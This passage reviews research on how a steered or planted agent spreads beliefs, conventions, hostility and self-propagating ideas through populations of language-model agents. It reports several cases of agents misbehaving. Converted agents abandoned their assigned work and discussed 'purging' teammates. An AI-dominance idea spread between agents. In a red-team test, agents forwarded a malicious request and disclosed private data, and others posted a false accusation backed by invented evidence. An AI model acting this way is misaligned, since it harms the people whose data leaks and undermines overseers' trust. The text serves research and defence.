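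A simpler explanation for the first row is that nearly every listener in the dense network was close to the persuader, so most started out agreeing and their beliefs had less room to rise. The researchers acknowledge that network position and starting belief are linked. This explanation does not account for the second row, where starting beliefs were spread around 0.5, but that result also depends on a single dense network. A steering experiment could break the link between position and starting belief by assigning starting beliefs at random.

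### Direct and relayed exposure

The simulator logs every post an agent sees, who wrote it, and how it reached the agent, so the researchers can distinguish a persuader's own posts from content that started with a persuader but arrived through another listener who was on that persuader's side at the time. They count both kinds of exposure for each listener in each round, then fit a regression that uses these counts to predict the change in the listener's belief. The table shows the change associated with one more exposure in the runs with two persuaders.

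| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, for the statement | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, against | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Relayed, for the statement | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Relayed, against | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

Listeners saw about 50 direct posts from each side over the ten rounds. Posts from the persuader in favour were together associated with a rise of 0.16–0.26 in listeners' belief in the statement, and posts from the persuader against it with a fall of 0.22–0.32. Relayed posts against the statement were associated with a further fall of 0.015–0.053, while relayed posts in favour had little measurable effect.

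The researchers describe these numbers as associations, not causal effects, because they did not assign exposure at random. A listener that is already moving towards a persuader may follow it or comment on its posts, and so see more of them. To check for this, they controlled for the listener, round, network, topic and previous belief. The association with direct exposure kept its direction in every version of the analysis. The association with relayed exposure against the statement stopped being statistically significant when they controlled for network and topic, and became significant again when they added previous belief. The evidence for relayed influence is therefore weaker.

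The runs with a single persuader are the closest to a steering experiment. In these runs, even direct exposure had almost no association with belief, and the sign of the association differed between models. This may be because the listeners closest to the persuader started with the highest beliefs and so had the least room to rise. Once the regression included previous belief, the association was positive in all four models, but still below 0.001 per post. The logs are therefore not enough to establish that the persuader's posts caused the movement in these runs.

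The listeners' posts alone would not have shown how often their beliefs changed. Listeners announced a reversal of opinion in only 0.2% of their messages and softened a position in 12%, while their belief scores moved much more often. The persuaders' plans were also an unreliable guide to what they wrote, since only 73% of the persuasion techniques they planned to use, such as appealing to what others think, appeared in their text.

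Replacing the persuader's prompt with a steering vector would remove its fixed position, its goal of convincing others, and its instructions to post strategically and watch their reactions. An agent steered only towards agreeing with carbon taxes might rarely mention them, and its peers would then see fewer relevant posts. The simulator also records the persuader's belief as 1.0 without asking it, whereas the experimenter would have to measure a steered agent's belief in every round. All four models are closed, so outside researchers would have to run the steered agent on a different model.

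To separate direct from relayed influence, the experimenter would still have to control which posts each agent sees. The simulator already does this to some extent, since each post from an account that an agent does not follow has a 30% chance of being eligible for that agent's feed. Comparing agents for which such a post became eligible with similar agents for which it did not would come closer to a causal estimate than counting all exposures.

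## How one planted agent changes conventions and cooperation

A planted agent can change what others do without changing what they believe, because many choices are useful only if others make them too. Ye and Zino (2024) give the example of a crowded sidewalk in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*. It matters little which side people walk on as long as everyone picks the same one. A convention is a shared choice among equally good options. A norm is similar, but the group may punish people who break it.

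### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which pairs of players earn a reward for choosing the same word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of language models play it. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each then sees the other's choice. Each agent's prompt lists its last few interactions but doesn't mention a wider population, and agents earn nothing for agreement across the group.

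With only two words, Q and M, the first rounds for Llama 3.1 70B look like this:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It picked Q and its partner picked M | 95% |
| It picked M and its partner picked Q | 0.5% |
| It picked Q, then M, and failed both times | 55% |
| It picked M, then Q, and failed both times | 85% |

In the first round, the agent picks each word about half the time. After a mismatch, it nearly always switches to its partner's word, and after a match it keeps its own. In the third round, agents with a mixed history lean towards M. The last two rows add up to 140%, but they would add up to 100% if the two words were interchangeable to the model, because each row is the mirror image of the other. As more agents use M, it succeeds more often, which makes agents stick to it.

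All 40 populations of 24 Llama 3.1 agents agreed on M. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 populations chose one word and 14 chose the other. Flint Ashery and colleagues use "strong convention" for the word that usually wins and "weak convention" for the other. An experimenter who tests only a single agent's first choice would miss the population's preference.

### The minority that overturns a human convention

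Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30 in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Random pairs named a picture of a face, earning money if their names matched and losing some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25–31% confederates, most of the other participants adopted it. Adoption reached 72–100% in the groups with 25–27% confederates. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name caught on only in the group with the extra confederate.

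A simple model explains the jump. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners' choices and use whichever name was more common, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Let C be the committed share of the group, p the share of all choices that use the new name, and f(p) the chance that a person's memory favours it. Once the group has settled,

$$p = C + (1-C)\,f(p)$$

At C = 20%, this has a solution where fewer than 2% of the uncommitted people use the new name, so the name stops spreading there. Above about 24%, that solution disappears, and each person who switches exposes others to the new name until nearly everyone uses it. Centola and colleagues found a threshold of 24.3% for large populations in their own simulations, which use the same memory length. They do not expect the threshold to be 25% everywhere. For example, shorter memories lower it, and attachment to the old convention raises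 it slightly.

One committed person has almost no chance under this rule. In a group of 24, the probability that this person accounts for at least half of someone's last 12 partners is about five in a million.

### Thresholds in language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four language models. They started each population in full agreement on one word, added agents that always gave the other word, and recorded the smallest number of these agents that converted the rest.

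| Model | Population | Committed agents needed against the strong convention | Committed agents needed against the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold depends so heavily on the model and the word that the human threshold of 25% is not a useful default for language models, although it lies well inside this range. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), 25% was enough: six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention after 162 interactions.

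The case of a single agent converting 47 others is the most relevant result for a steering experiment. The agent seems to have made a real difference, since Llama 3 populations without a committed agent stayed with the weak word, but the result comes from three runs. The set-up also made conversion easier, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions, while the other models' agents remembered five. With a memory of three and the simple majority rule above, the chance that a lone agent accounts for most of another agent's memory is about 1 in 750, far higher than for people who remember 12 partners.

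Matched runs without steering matter here too, as the zero for Llama 3.1 shows. These populations abandoned the weak word on their own, so a planted agent promoting the strong word would have appeared to succeed even if it had no influence.

### Indirect routes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated thresholds for every pair among eight words in large populations of four other models and found even larger differences. In populations of a distilled DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could replace one word with another, but reversing that change took more than 63%. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and others could not be overturned at any share.

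Because the threshold depends on both the old word and the new one, committed agents can sometimes change a convention with a smaller share of the population by going through an intermediate word. They first move the population to a word that replaces the old one more easily, and then from there to the target. This sometimes allows a change that would otherwise be impossible, but fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller committed share in total than the direct change. Making a third word available without anyone promoting it lowered the threshold more often than a planned detour did.

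The committed agents can sometimes stop early and still change the convention. When three words were available and a direct change was possible, they could do this in 66–84% of cases, but in 3–13% of cases stopping too early let the third word take over. So if the experimenter switches off steering midway, a population that leaves the steered convention might not return to its old one.

### When one agent can be enough

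A single agent is a tiny share of a large population, so it can only trigger a change there that needs almost no push. It has more room for influence in a small group, both because it is a larger share (25% of a group of four) and because the group's outcome is less predictable to begin with. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of different sizes from the models' measured choice probabilities, with no agent committed to a word. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", they agreed on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

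Chance in the first few interactions determines what small groups agree on, while the model's tendencies determine it in large ones. Those tendencies may be the opposite of what a single agent prefers. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A steered agent that speaks early in a small group could therefore set a convention that it could not change in a large one. The same randomness makes the effect of steering harder to measure. If steering raised the chance of one outcome from 60% to 80%, an experiment would need about 40 groups in each condition for the difference to be two standard errors above zero.

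The thresholds also apply only to committed agents that always use the new name. If they used it only 62% of the time, like the moderately steered agent in the earlier toy example, the threshold in the simple memory model would rise from 24% to about 43%. Before the group starts, the experimenter can test the steered agent by giving it a history of successful rounds with the old name and seeing whether it still picks the new one.

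*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when models from seven families play the naming game together, the stronger model's convention takes over, so a small steered model may have little influence on stronger peers. Influence may also depend on which agents meet, but *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) points out that earlier studies let every agent meet every other one.

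A minority too small to win over the rest of the population can still prevent agreement. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' study, populations with a minority below the threshold settled into a mixture of both words. In Dhayalkar's opinion simulations, every Llama population reached consensus without stubborn agents, but none did when 10% of the agents were stubborn.

Openly opposing a norm doesn't reliably reduce conformity either. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents went along with a norm that 80% of them opposed, because each thought the others supported it. When one agent spoke against the norm and invited others to join, conformity fell by less than 10 percentage points in six of eight models, though it dropped from 87% to 58% in GPT-4o. Among the models that responded, hinting that several others shared the concern reduced conformity more than revealing how many actually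 did. The unresponsive models kept conforming whatever they were told.

### One cooperative agent in a team

In the naming game, every agent benefits from adopting the group's word. Cooperation is harder to spread when each side can gain by refusing to cooperate. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one trained agent could spread cooperation in the Red-Black Game, a team version of the prisoner's dilemma.

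Two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, teammates give their recommendations and reasons one after another, then vote on whether to cooperate or defect. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three, five and ten in three of the rounds. The agents' prompts include the results of earlier rounds but not the discussions.

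In the main experiments, the other team always defected. A team that cooperated lost 6 points instead of 3, but raised the two teams' combined score from −6 to 0. The cooperation that spread in these teams was therefore a willingness to put the combined score first, even when the other team took advantage of it.

Hsing and colleagues created the cooperative agent, which they call a seed, by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on persuasive arguments for cooperating, even after a betrayal. A larger model, Kimi K2, wrote the arguments. The other four team members were unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B. In three scenarios that the training had not covered, one seed raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. A team of five seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time.

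Part of this increase comes from the seed's own vote, not its influence on peers. Suppose the unmodified agents vote independently. For a team of five to cooperate 24.8% of the time, each agent must vote to cooperate with a probability of about 36%. If one of the five always votes to cooperate, only two of the other four need to join it, and the team would cooperate 45% of the time even if the other four voted as before. The actual teammates communicate before voting, so their votes are not independent and the true figure could be lower.

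Two of the controls are therefore better comparisons than the unmodified team:

| One agent in the team of five | Team cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25% |
| Seed that states its vote but gives no arguments | 38% |
| Agent fine-tuned on general reasoning | 41% |
| Seed that argues normally | 62% |

The seed's arguments seem to account for a little over 20 percentage points, which is still a large effect. After the seed's arguments, 61 votes by unmodified teammates changed towards cooperation and 28 changed away from it, which also shows direct influence. In a separate game with voluntary contributions to a common fund, Hsing and colleagues measured only the unmodified agents, whose contributions rose from 58.5 to 65.8 with one seed and to 73.4 with four.

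Training was not the only way to get this result. One agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the seed when given the ordinary prompt, but better when given a prompt that told it to cooperate. Kimi K2 did worse than the seed it had helped train, even with the cooperative prompt. Steering might make an agent more cooperative without making it better at arguing for cooperation, so it could behave more like the silent seed than the persuasive one. Experiments that use steering vectors in economic games can test this.

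Seeds also changed cooperation among other models, in both directions. In five runs per scenario, one Qwen seed raised cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B teammates from about 65% to 92%. A seed trained to argue for defection lowered it from 62% to 13%.

### Does cooperation last and spread?

After some teams had reached high cooperation, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three. Both rates are far above the 24.8% of teams that had never had a seed, but two things complicate the comparison. The new agents still saw the results of earlier rounds, which could encourage them to keep cooperating. The test also included scenarios from the seed's training, such as sharing vaccines in a pandemic, where cooperation lasted especially well. Unmodified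 Qwen3-14B had already scored 138 out of 150 in that scenario in an earlier comparison of models, so its cooperation may not have needed a seed.

Teams of 10 and 15 cooperated 98–100% of the time when a fifth of their members (two or three agents, not one) were seeds. Everyone in these teams hears every argument. Hsing and colleagues also placed seeds in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents trade in pairs to survive. The headline comparison there, 91.5% successful trades against 21.6%, is between a fully trained population and a fully untrained one, so it doesn't measure spread.

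Untrained agents completed 34.8% of their trades with each other in populations without seeds, 34.5% in populations with 20% seeds, 30.2% with 40% and 38.2% with 50%. Trades between a seed and an untrained agent succeeded about 80% of the time, but most of that cooperation did not carry over to trades without a seed. Untrained agents traded much better with each other only late in the runs with 50% seeds. A steered agent may likewise influence a group discussion far more than a network of private conversations.

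### Misalignment contagion

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) asked whether a game can make its players less cooperative in their general attitudes. They call the spread of harmful attitudes between models "misalignment contagion". They steered the models by adding text to prompts, without altering activations.

Three agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome. In Stag Hunt, cooperation gives the highest payoff, but only if the other player cooperates too. In each round, the agents exchanged one short message and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each opponent. The researchers ran more than 3,500 games with four models.

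The default player's prompt described it as a competitive game player and told it to follow the rules. A malicious player's prompt added that it should win by any means, including lying. A benevolent player's prompt told it to try to win while valuing honesty and other people's well-being. Some groups had three default players, and mixed groups had one of each kind.

Before and after the game, the default player answered 1,000 yes/no questions about each of 12 traits. Its score for each trait was the share of answers that matched the trait. Six traits were pro-social, such as agreeableness, and two concerned attitudes to risk. The other four were anti-social: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, willingness to manipulate people, and the belief that the ends justify the means. The table shows the average change in these four, in percentage points.

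| Model | Three default players | Mixed group | Mixed group, system prompt repeated | Mixed group, traits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more anti-social even without a malicious player, and more so in mixed groups, especially Llama. Llama's agreeableness also fell by 32 points in mixed groups, compared with 17 among default players. But gpt-oss barely changed on the anti-social traits, and Qwen moved in the opposite direction. Anti-social behavior therefore spread to only some of the models, even in a competitive game with a player told to lie.

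The mixed groups replace one default player with a malicious player and another with a benevolent one, so they do not isolate the malicious player's effect. The benevolent player may have offset some of the harm. A group with one malicious and two default players would be a better test. The changes among three default players may not be contagion, since competing for points or being betrayed could change an agent's answers without any attitude passing between players. Having an agent play the same rounds against simple programmed opponents would help separate these explanations.

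### Why reminders of traits worked better

As a possible remedy, Chang and colleagues repeated the system prompt (the instructions that set up an agent's role) before every turn in the mixed groups. The default players became more anti-social on average in all four models, probably because the default prompt mentions competition but not kindness or cooperation. The models' friendlier tendencies came from training, so repeating the prompt strengthened only the competitive ones.

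They instead put those tendencies into words. Before the game, they identified the traits on which the model scored above 85%. During the game, they repeated the system prompt and added random statements expressing these traits, for example that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. This worked better than repeating the system prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons across models and traits. Even so, Llama's anti-social scores still rose by 10 points on average. In three of the four models, the default players also won more often with the added statements than with the repeated prompt alone.

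Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the added statements came from the same question sets that the researchers used to measure the traits. A model that has just read that it values kindness can easily agree with a similar statement. To test whether it also treats the other players better, the experimenter could compare how often it cooperates with and without the added statements.

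## How unaltered agents pass the influence on

In most of these experiments, the peers read the planted agent's messages directly. In a large system, the planted agent could reach most agents only through other agents. The simulated social network with persuaders gave only weak evidence of this indirect influence.

The averaging rules predict that relayed influence fades. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it and ψ is 0.6, moving the planted agent by 1 moves the first peer by 0.6, the second by 0.36 and the fifth by 0.08. Influence between language models fades roughly like this in some cases but not in others, depending on what the later agents can read.

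### A preference hidden behind a number

Language models associate some numbers with unrelated concepts. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 613, for example, makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a preference travels along a chain of six copies of the model. They told the first agent in its prompt that it loved a certain number and should spread this love, and gave the other five ordinary prompts. Each agent wrote an answer and then an instruction for the next agent. In a second arrangement, replies also travelled back along the chain to the first agent.

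The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a single agent and, for each target animal, kept the ten that made the agent most likely to name it. After each conversation, they showed every agent the messages it had sent or received and asked 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded conversations that mentioned the target animal (under 1%). They also ran conversations about ten random numbers, because enthusiasm for any number changed the agents' answers.

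The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal after conversations about the selected numbers than after conversations about random ones.

| Animal | Planted agent | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Peer 4 | Peer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
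| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Median of all ten animals | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A ratio of 1 means no effect. From the first peer to the fifth, the amount by which the median ratio exceeds 1 shrinks by about 30% per step, close to the steady decline the averaging rules predict. The effect was statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the third peer and for three at the fifth. Sending replies back along the chain made little difference.

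Weckbecker and colleagues also report that the last agent named one animal up to 437 times as often as the model normally does. That figure is misleading on its own because it comes from the best of the ten numbers, and because random numbers also caused large increases in the most extreme cases. Compared with random numbers, the largest increase at the last agent was 7.2-fold.

The agents discuss the number openly but never mention the animal in their messages. Each peer is a copy of the same model, so it has the same association between the number and the animal. Each agent can therefore recreate the hidden preference from the number, so the messages don't have to carry it. A peer running on a different model might start to favour the number without any change in its favourite animal.

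The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In chains of three agents, the researchers compared ten numbers that had lowered a single agent's accuracy with ten that had raised it. The test had 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

| | Numbers chosen for low accuracy | Numbers chosen for high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted agent | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Peer 1 | 73.2% | 73.8% |
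| Peer 2 | 73.8% | 74.2% |

The difference at the second peer is statistically clear but amounts to about three questions. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about either kind of number lowered the agents' scores by at least 4 points, far more than the choice of number did.

A steered agent might also leave hidden traces in its text. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers steered a model while it wrote harmless-looking sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model picked up the bias, and the researchers could recover a vector similar to the original steering vector from the sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers carried over even when the biased model only paraphrased ordinary text for the training data. But training on whole datasets changed these models' parameters.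 A peer in a conversation reads a few messages and its parameters stay the same, so it may not pick up a steered trait from unrelated text.

### Hostility that survives a summary

Many systems give agents a running summary of a long conversation instead of the full transcript. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hostility can pass through such summaries. The study simulated Reddit threads about political posts in 200 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same setup, except that the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. The later agents had neutral prompts, and all agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

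A classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each message from 0 to 1. The researchers left out the first agent's messages and measured how much its hostility raised the average score of the rest. The table shows this increase for short threads in which each message replies to the one before.

| What later agents read | Rise in their average toxicity | Toxicity of the last message in hostile runs |
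|---|---|---|
| All earlier messages | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Only the previous message | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| The previous message and a summary | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Only a summary | 0.012 | 0.033 |

When agents read only the previous message, the hostility had almost disappeared by the end of the thread. Adding a summary hardly changed the average toxicity, but it made the last message almost nine times as toxic. The summary seems to have preserved hostility that would otherwise have faded as it passed from agent to agent.

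The summaries looked harmless, with an average toxicity of 0.085 in the hostile runs and none reaching 0.5, the level at which the researchers would flag a text. But a summary can describe a discussion as heated without repeating any insults, and the next agent may still respond with hostility. The summariser was instructed to capture the tone as well as the main points, which probably encouraged such descriptions.

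Wang and colleagues measure this hidden influence with the sub-threshold propagation gap. If M<sub>t</sub> is the summary at step t, v<sub>t+1</sub> is the next message and τ is the classifier's threshold, the gap is

$$SPG(\tau) = E[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{hostile}] - E[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{constructive}]$$

This measure is the difference in toxicity between messages from the two kinds of run, counting only messages written after a summary that the classifier passed. It was 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140 for agents that read both the summary and the previous message, and stayed about the same when the researchers lowered the classifier's threshold to 0.03.

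Some of this gap comes from the hostile message itself, which the first of these agents also read. When agents read only a summary, the gap was 0.097, which is hard to reconcile with the average rise of 0.012 in the table. The classifier passed every summary, so the two measures should cover nearly the same messages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 0.015 (standard error 0.008), even though agents also read the previous message. How much hostility summaries carry is therefore uncertain, and it seems to depend heavily on the model.

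The researchers also tried to stop the spread. Removing or rewriting hostile messages before the system stored them reduced the gap to less than 0.001. This is unsurprising, because later agents then never read the hostile text in any form. Rewriting the finished summaries left the gap at 0.086. This shows a limit of filtering by score, because the system rewrote only summaries that scored above 0.5, and no summary in the untreated runs did. The researchers conclude that systems should clean up messages before summarising them.

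Hostility spread less in threads that branched more. When agents could read all earlier messages, a single hostile reply raised later toxicity by 0.107 in a thread where each message got three replies, and by 0.025 where each got five. The other agents' replies probably diluted its effect. In the three-reply thread, the rise roughly doubled to 0.225 when the hostile agent replied several times.

### Ideas that agents save and repeat

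Agents can also preserve an idea on purpose. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that, once adopted, lead agents to pass them on. They used an automated search to find versions that spread well, then planted each idea in one agent's prompt. Some ideas were benign, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans.

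In the first setting, six agents worked on a coding project, and the planted agent could only send direct messages. A second model read the notes each of the other agents had saved for its future self, and counted an agent as converted only if its notes clearly advocated the idea. Benign ideas spread among Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The AI-dominance idea spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents.

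Some converted Gemini agents dropped their assigned work and discussed "purging" teammates that had not joined. They did this even in conversations without the planted agent, so they were no longer just replying to it. However, few agents adopted an idea when the planted agent could contact only one of the others. The idea usually failed to spread at the second step, from that agent to the next.

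The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then the system erased their conversation but kept their files. Each converted agent then met agents that had never encountered the idea, relying only on its saved files. The researchers tested beliefs and also instructions to act, from writing a cryptocurrency advert to deleting files.

For the most successful versions of these instructions, the conversion rate stayed roughly constant from step to step after a small early drop. This does not mean that a single chain would last. The rate counts only meetings that involve a converted agent, and the researchers started each step with several of them when they could. At a rate of 55%, a chain in which each agent meets only one other has a 0.3% chance of lasting ten steps. If each converted agent meets n others and converts each with probability p, the average number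 of converted agents grows only when

$$np > 1$$

At 55%, two meetings per agent are just enough.

How often converted agents converted others depended heavily on where they saved the text. Most put it in a file that the system adds to their prompt at the start of every session, and these agents converted 55% of the agents they met. Agents that saved it elsewhere converted 17%, mainly because 68% of their meetings failed without a proper attempt to pass it on.

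An idea could also keep spreading after losing its original content. In one chain, a message about AI rights became a habit of agents acknowledging each other. In another, a claim about American dominance became a reminder that the agents depended on Linux. The researchers still counted agents as converted if they were likely to pass something on, regardless of its content. The versions that kept their meaning usually led agents to copy the text word for word.

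Resistance varied by model here too, but general ability did not predict it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the planted text from its own file and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread the action instructions less, often because they got distracted and didn't mention them.

Adding a short warning to the new agents' prompts almost completely stopped the action instructions from spreading. The warning described ideas that promote their own spread and told agents to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. Some warned agents persuaded the converted agent to delete the text. The researchers then tried more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5 to find ones that could get past the warning, but none spread beyond the first new agent.

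The warning works well here because each of these messages contains an explicit request to pass it on. An agent steered towards pessimism or risk-taking would make no such request, so its peers might not apply the warning to its messages.

### Evidence from live platforms

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models and had weeks of shared history. In one test, the researchers messaged a single agent, asking for private data and telling it to forward the request. The message reached all six agents in the test, and each disclosed data and chose the next recipient. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

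The agents also passed the influence on in their own words. In another test, an attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and encouraged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented further evidence. When the attacker instead asked one agent to collect information from another, that agent wrote its own friendly request, with no sign of the attacker in it. A search for the original wording would therefore miss some of the influence.

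Resistance also spread. One agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. But these are case studies without matched runs, so they can't show how much the post contributed. Microsoft notes that leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been nearly immune to malicious messages in an earlier simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled on the live platform. These are different models, so the network may not explain the difference in results.

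Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for similar spread on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. After they removed one large spam campaign, about 700,000 posts remained. In around 2,000 of these, some 400 authors tried to start a self-spreading idea. In the most prominent case, seven accounts wrote most of the posts at regular intervals. Other agents joined in but stopped soon after the seven accounts did, so the idea probably never spread beyond its first readers. One mock religion lasted slightly longer, possibly because people took an interest in it.

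The contrast could arise because each agent in Microsoft's first test received a direct request from a colleague's agent, whereas Moltbook agents came across a public post among many others. Papadopoulos and colleagues' own experiments support this explanation. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them less trusting, and on a local copy of Moltbook, unrelated posts diluted the message until it died out.

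### Retelling and copying

Whether influence fades or lasts seems to depend mainly on whether later agents read a retelling or the original text. Each retelling can drop or change something, while a shared transcript, saved file or forwarded message gives later agents the same words again. The summaries preserved some of the influence, losing the insults but keeping the sense of conflict.

Retelling also changes messages in a predictable direction. In iterated learning, each learner in a chain sees only what the previous one produced. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a theoretical result that what is passed along such a chain drifts towards what the learners already expected. This fits the message about American dominance, which turned into a plain fact about computers, and the earlier finding that groups often drift towards their model's own view.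 A steered trait should therefore spread furthest when the peers already lean towards it.

The loss may be hard to see in the text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found texts that had passed through 100 rounds of AI-to-AI transmission more polished and credible than the originals, although the texts had lost facts, viewpoints and emotional force. In a steering experiment, the last messages in a chain might read well but contain little of the trait, so the experimenter needs to measure the trait itself at every step.

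To test whether unaltered agents pass on a steered trait, the experimenter can put the steered agent at the start of a chain, let each agent read only the previous agent's message, and compare the messages at each position with those from an unsteered run.

Steering might also change how often an agent tries to influence others. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a vector from the mystical, science-fiction style that many of their spreading messages shared. They then gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B a passion or belief and a tool for messaging other agents, and asked them what they wanted to do. Both models contacted another agent more often as steering strength increased, until Gemma's text became incoherent. No other agent took part, so the test doesn't show whether the extra messages would have persuaded anyone. The vector may also have captured more than style, because the prompts used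 to build it might have urged agents more strongly to spread their beliefs than the plain comparison prompts did.

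## How the steered agent responds to being steered

A steering vector changes more than the trait the experimenter chose, and peers respond to everything in the steered agent's messages. Beyond some strength, steering makes the text worse without strengthening the trait further. The agent may also report that something is wrong, or stop halfway through a message and correct itself.

### Why stronger steering stops working

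Bas and Novak varied the steering strength k from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. A second model rated each answer for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. For most of the 50 behaviours, the trait score peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and were close to zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

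Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this kind of rise and fall with a simplified language model. It has learned its training data perfectly, and a concept in it is just a set of tokens. For each token z, let M<sub>z</sub> be its average log-probability after prompts that express the concept, minus its average after prompts that don't. Steering then changes the token's probability from p<sub>z</sub> to

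$$p_z(k) = \frac{p_z\,e^{kM_z}}{\sum_y p_y\,e^{kM_y}}$$

Differentiating with respect to k gives

$$\frac{dp_z}{dk} = p_z(k)\left[M_z - \bar{M}(k)\right]$$

where M̄(k) is the mean of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this mean. But steering moves probability to tokens with a high M, which raises the mean until it passes every token except those with the highest M.

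Suppose an agent steered towards risk-taking is choosing an adjective for a plan, with these invented numbers:

| k | "careful" (M = 0) | "bold" (M = 1) | "reckless" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 64% |
| 6 | 0% | 7% | 93% |

"Bold" peaks at about k = 2 and then declines as "reckless" rises. The two risky words together keep increasing, but the agent eventually repeats the same word over and over, so a rater who reads the whole answer would probably see little of the trait in it.

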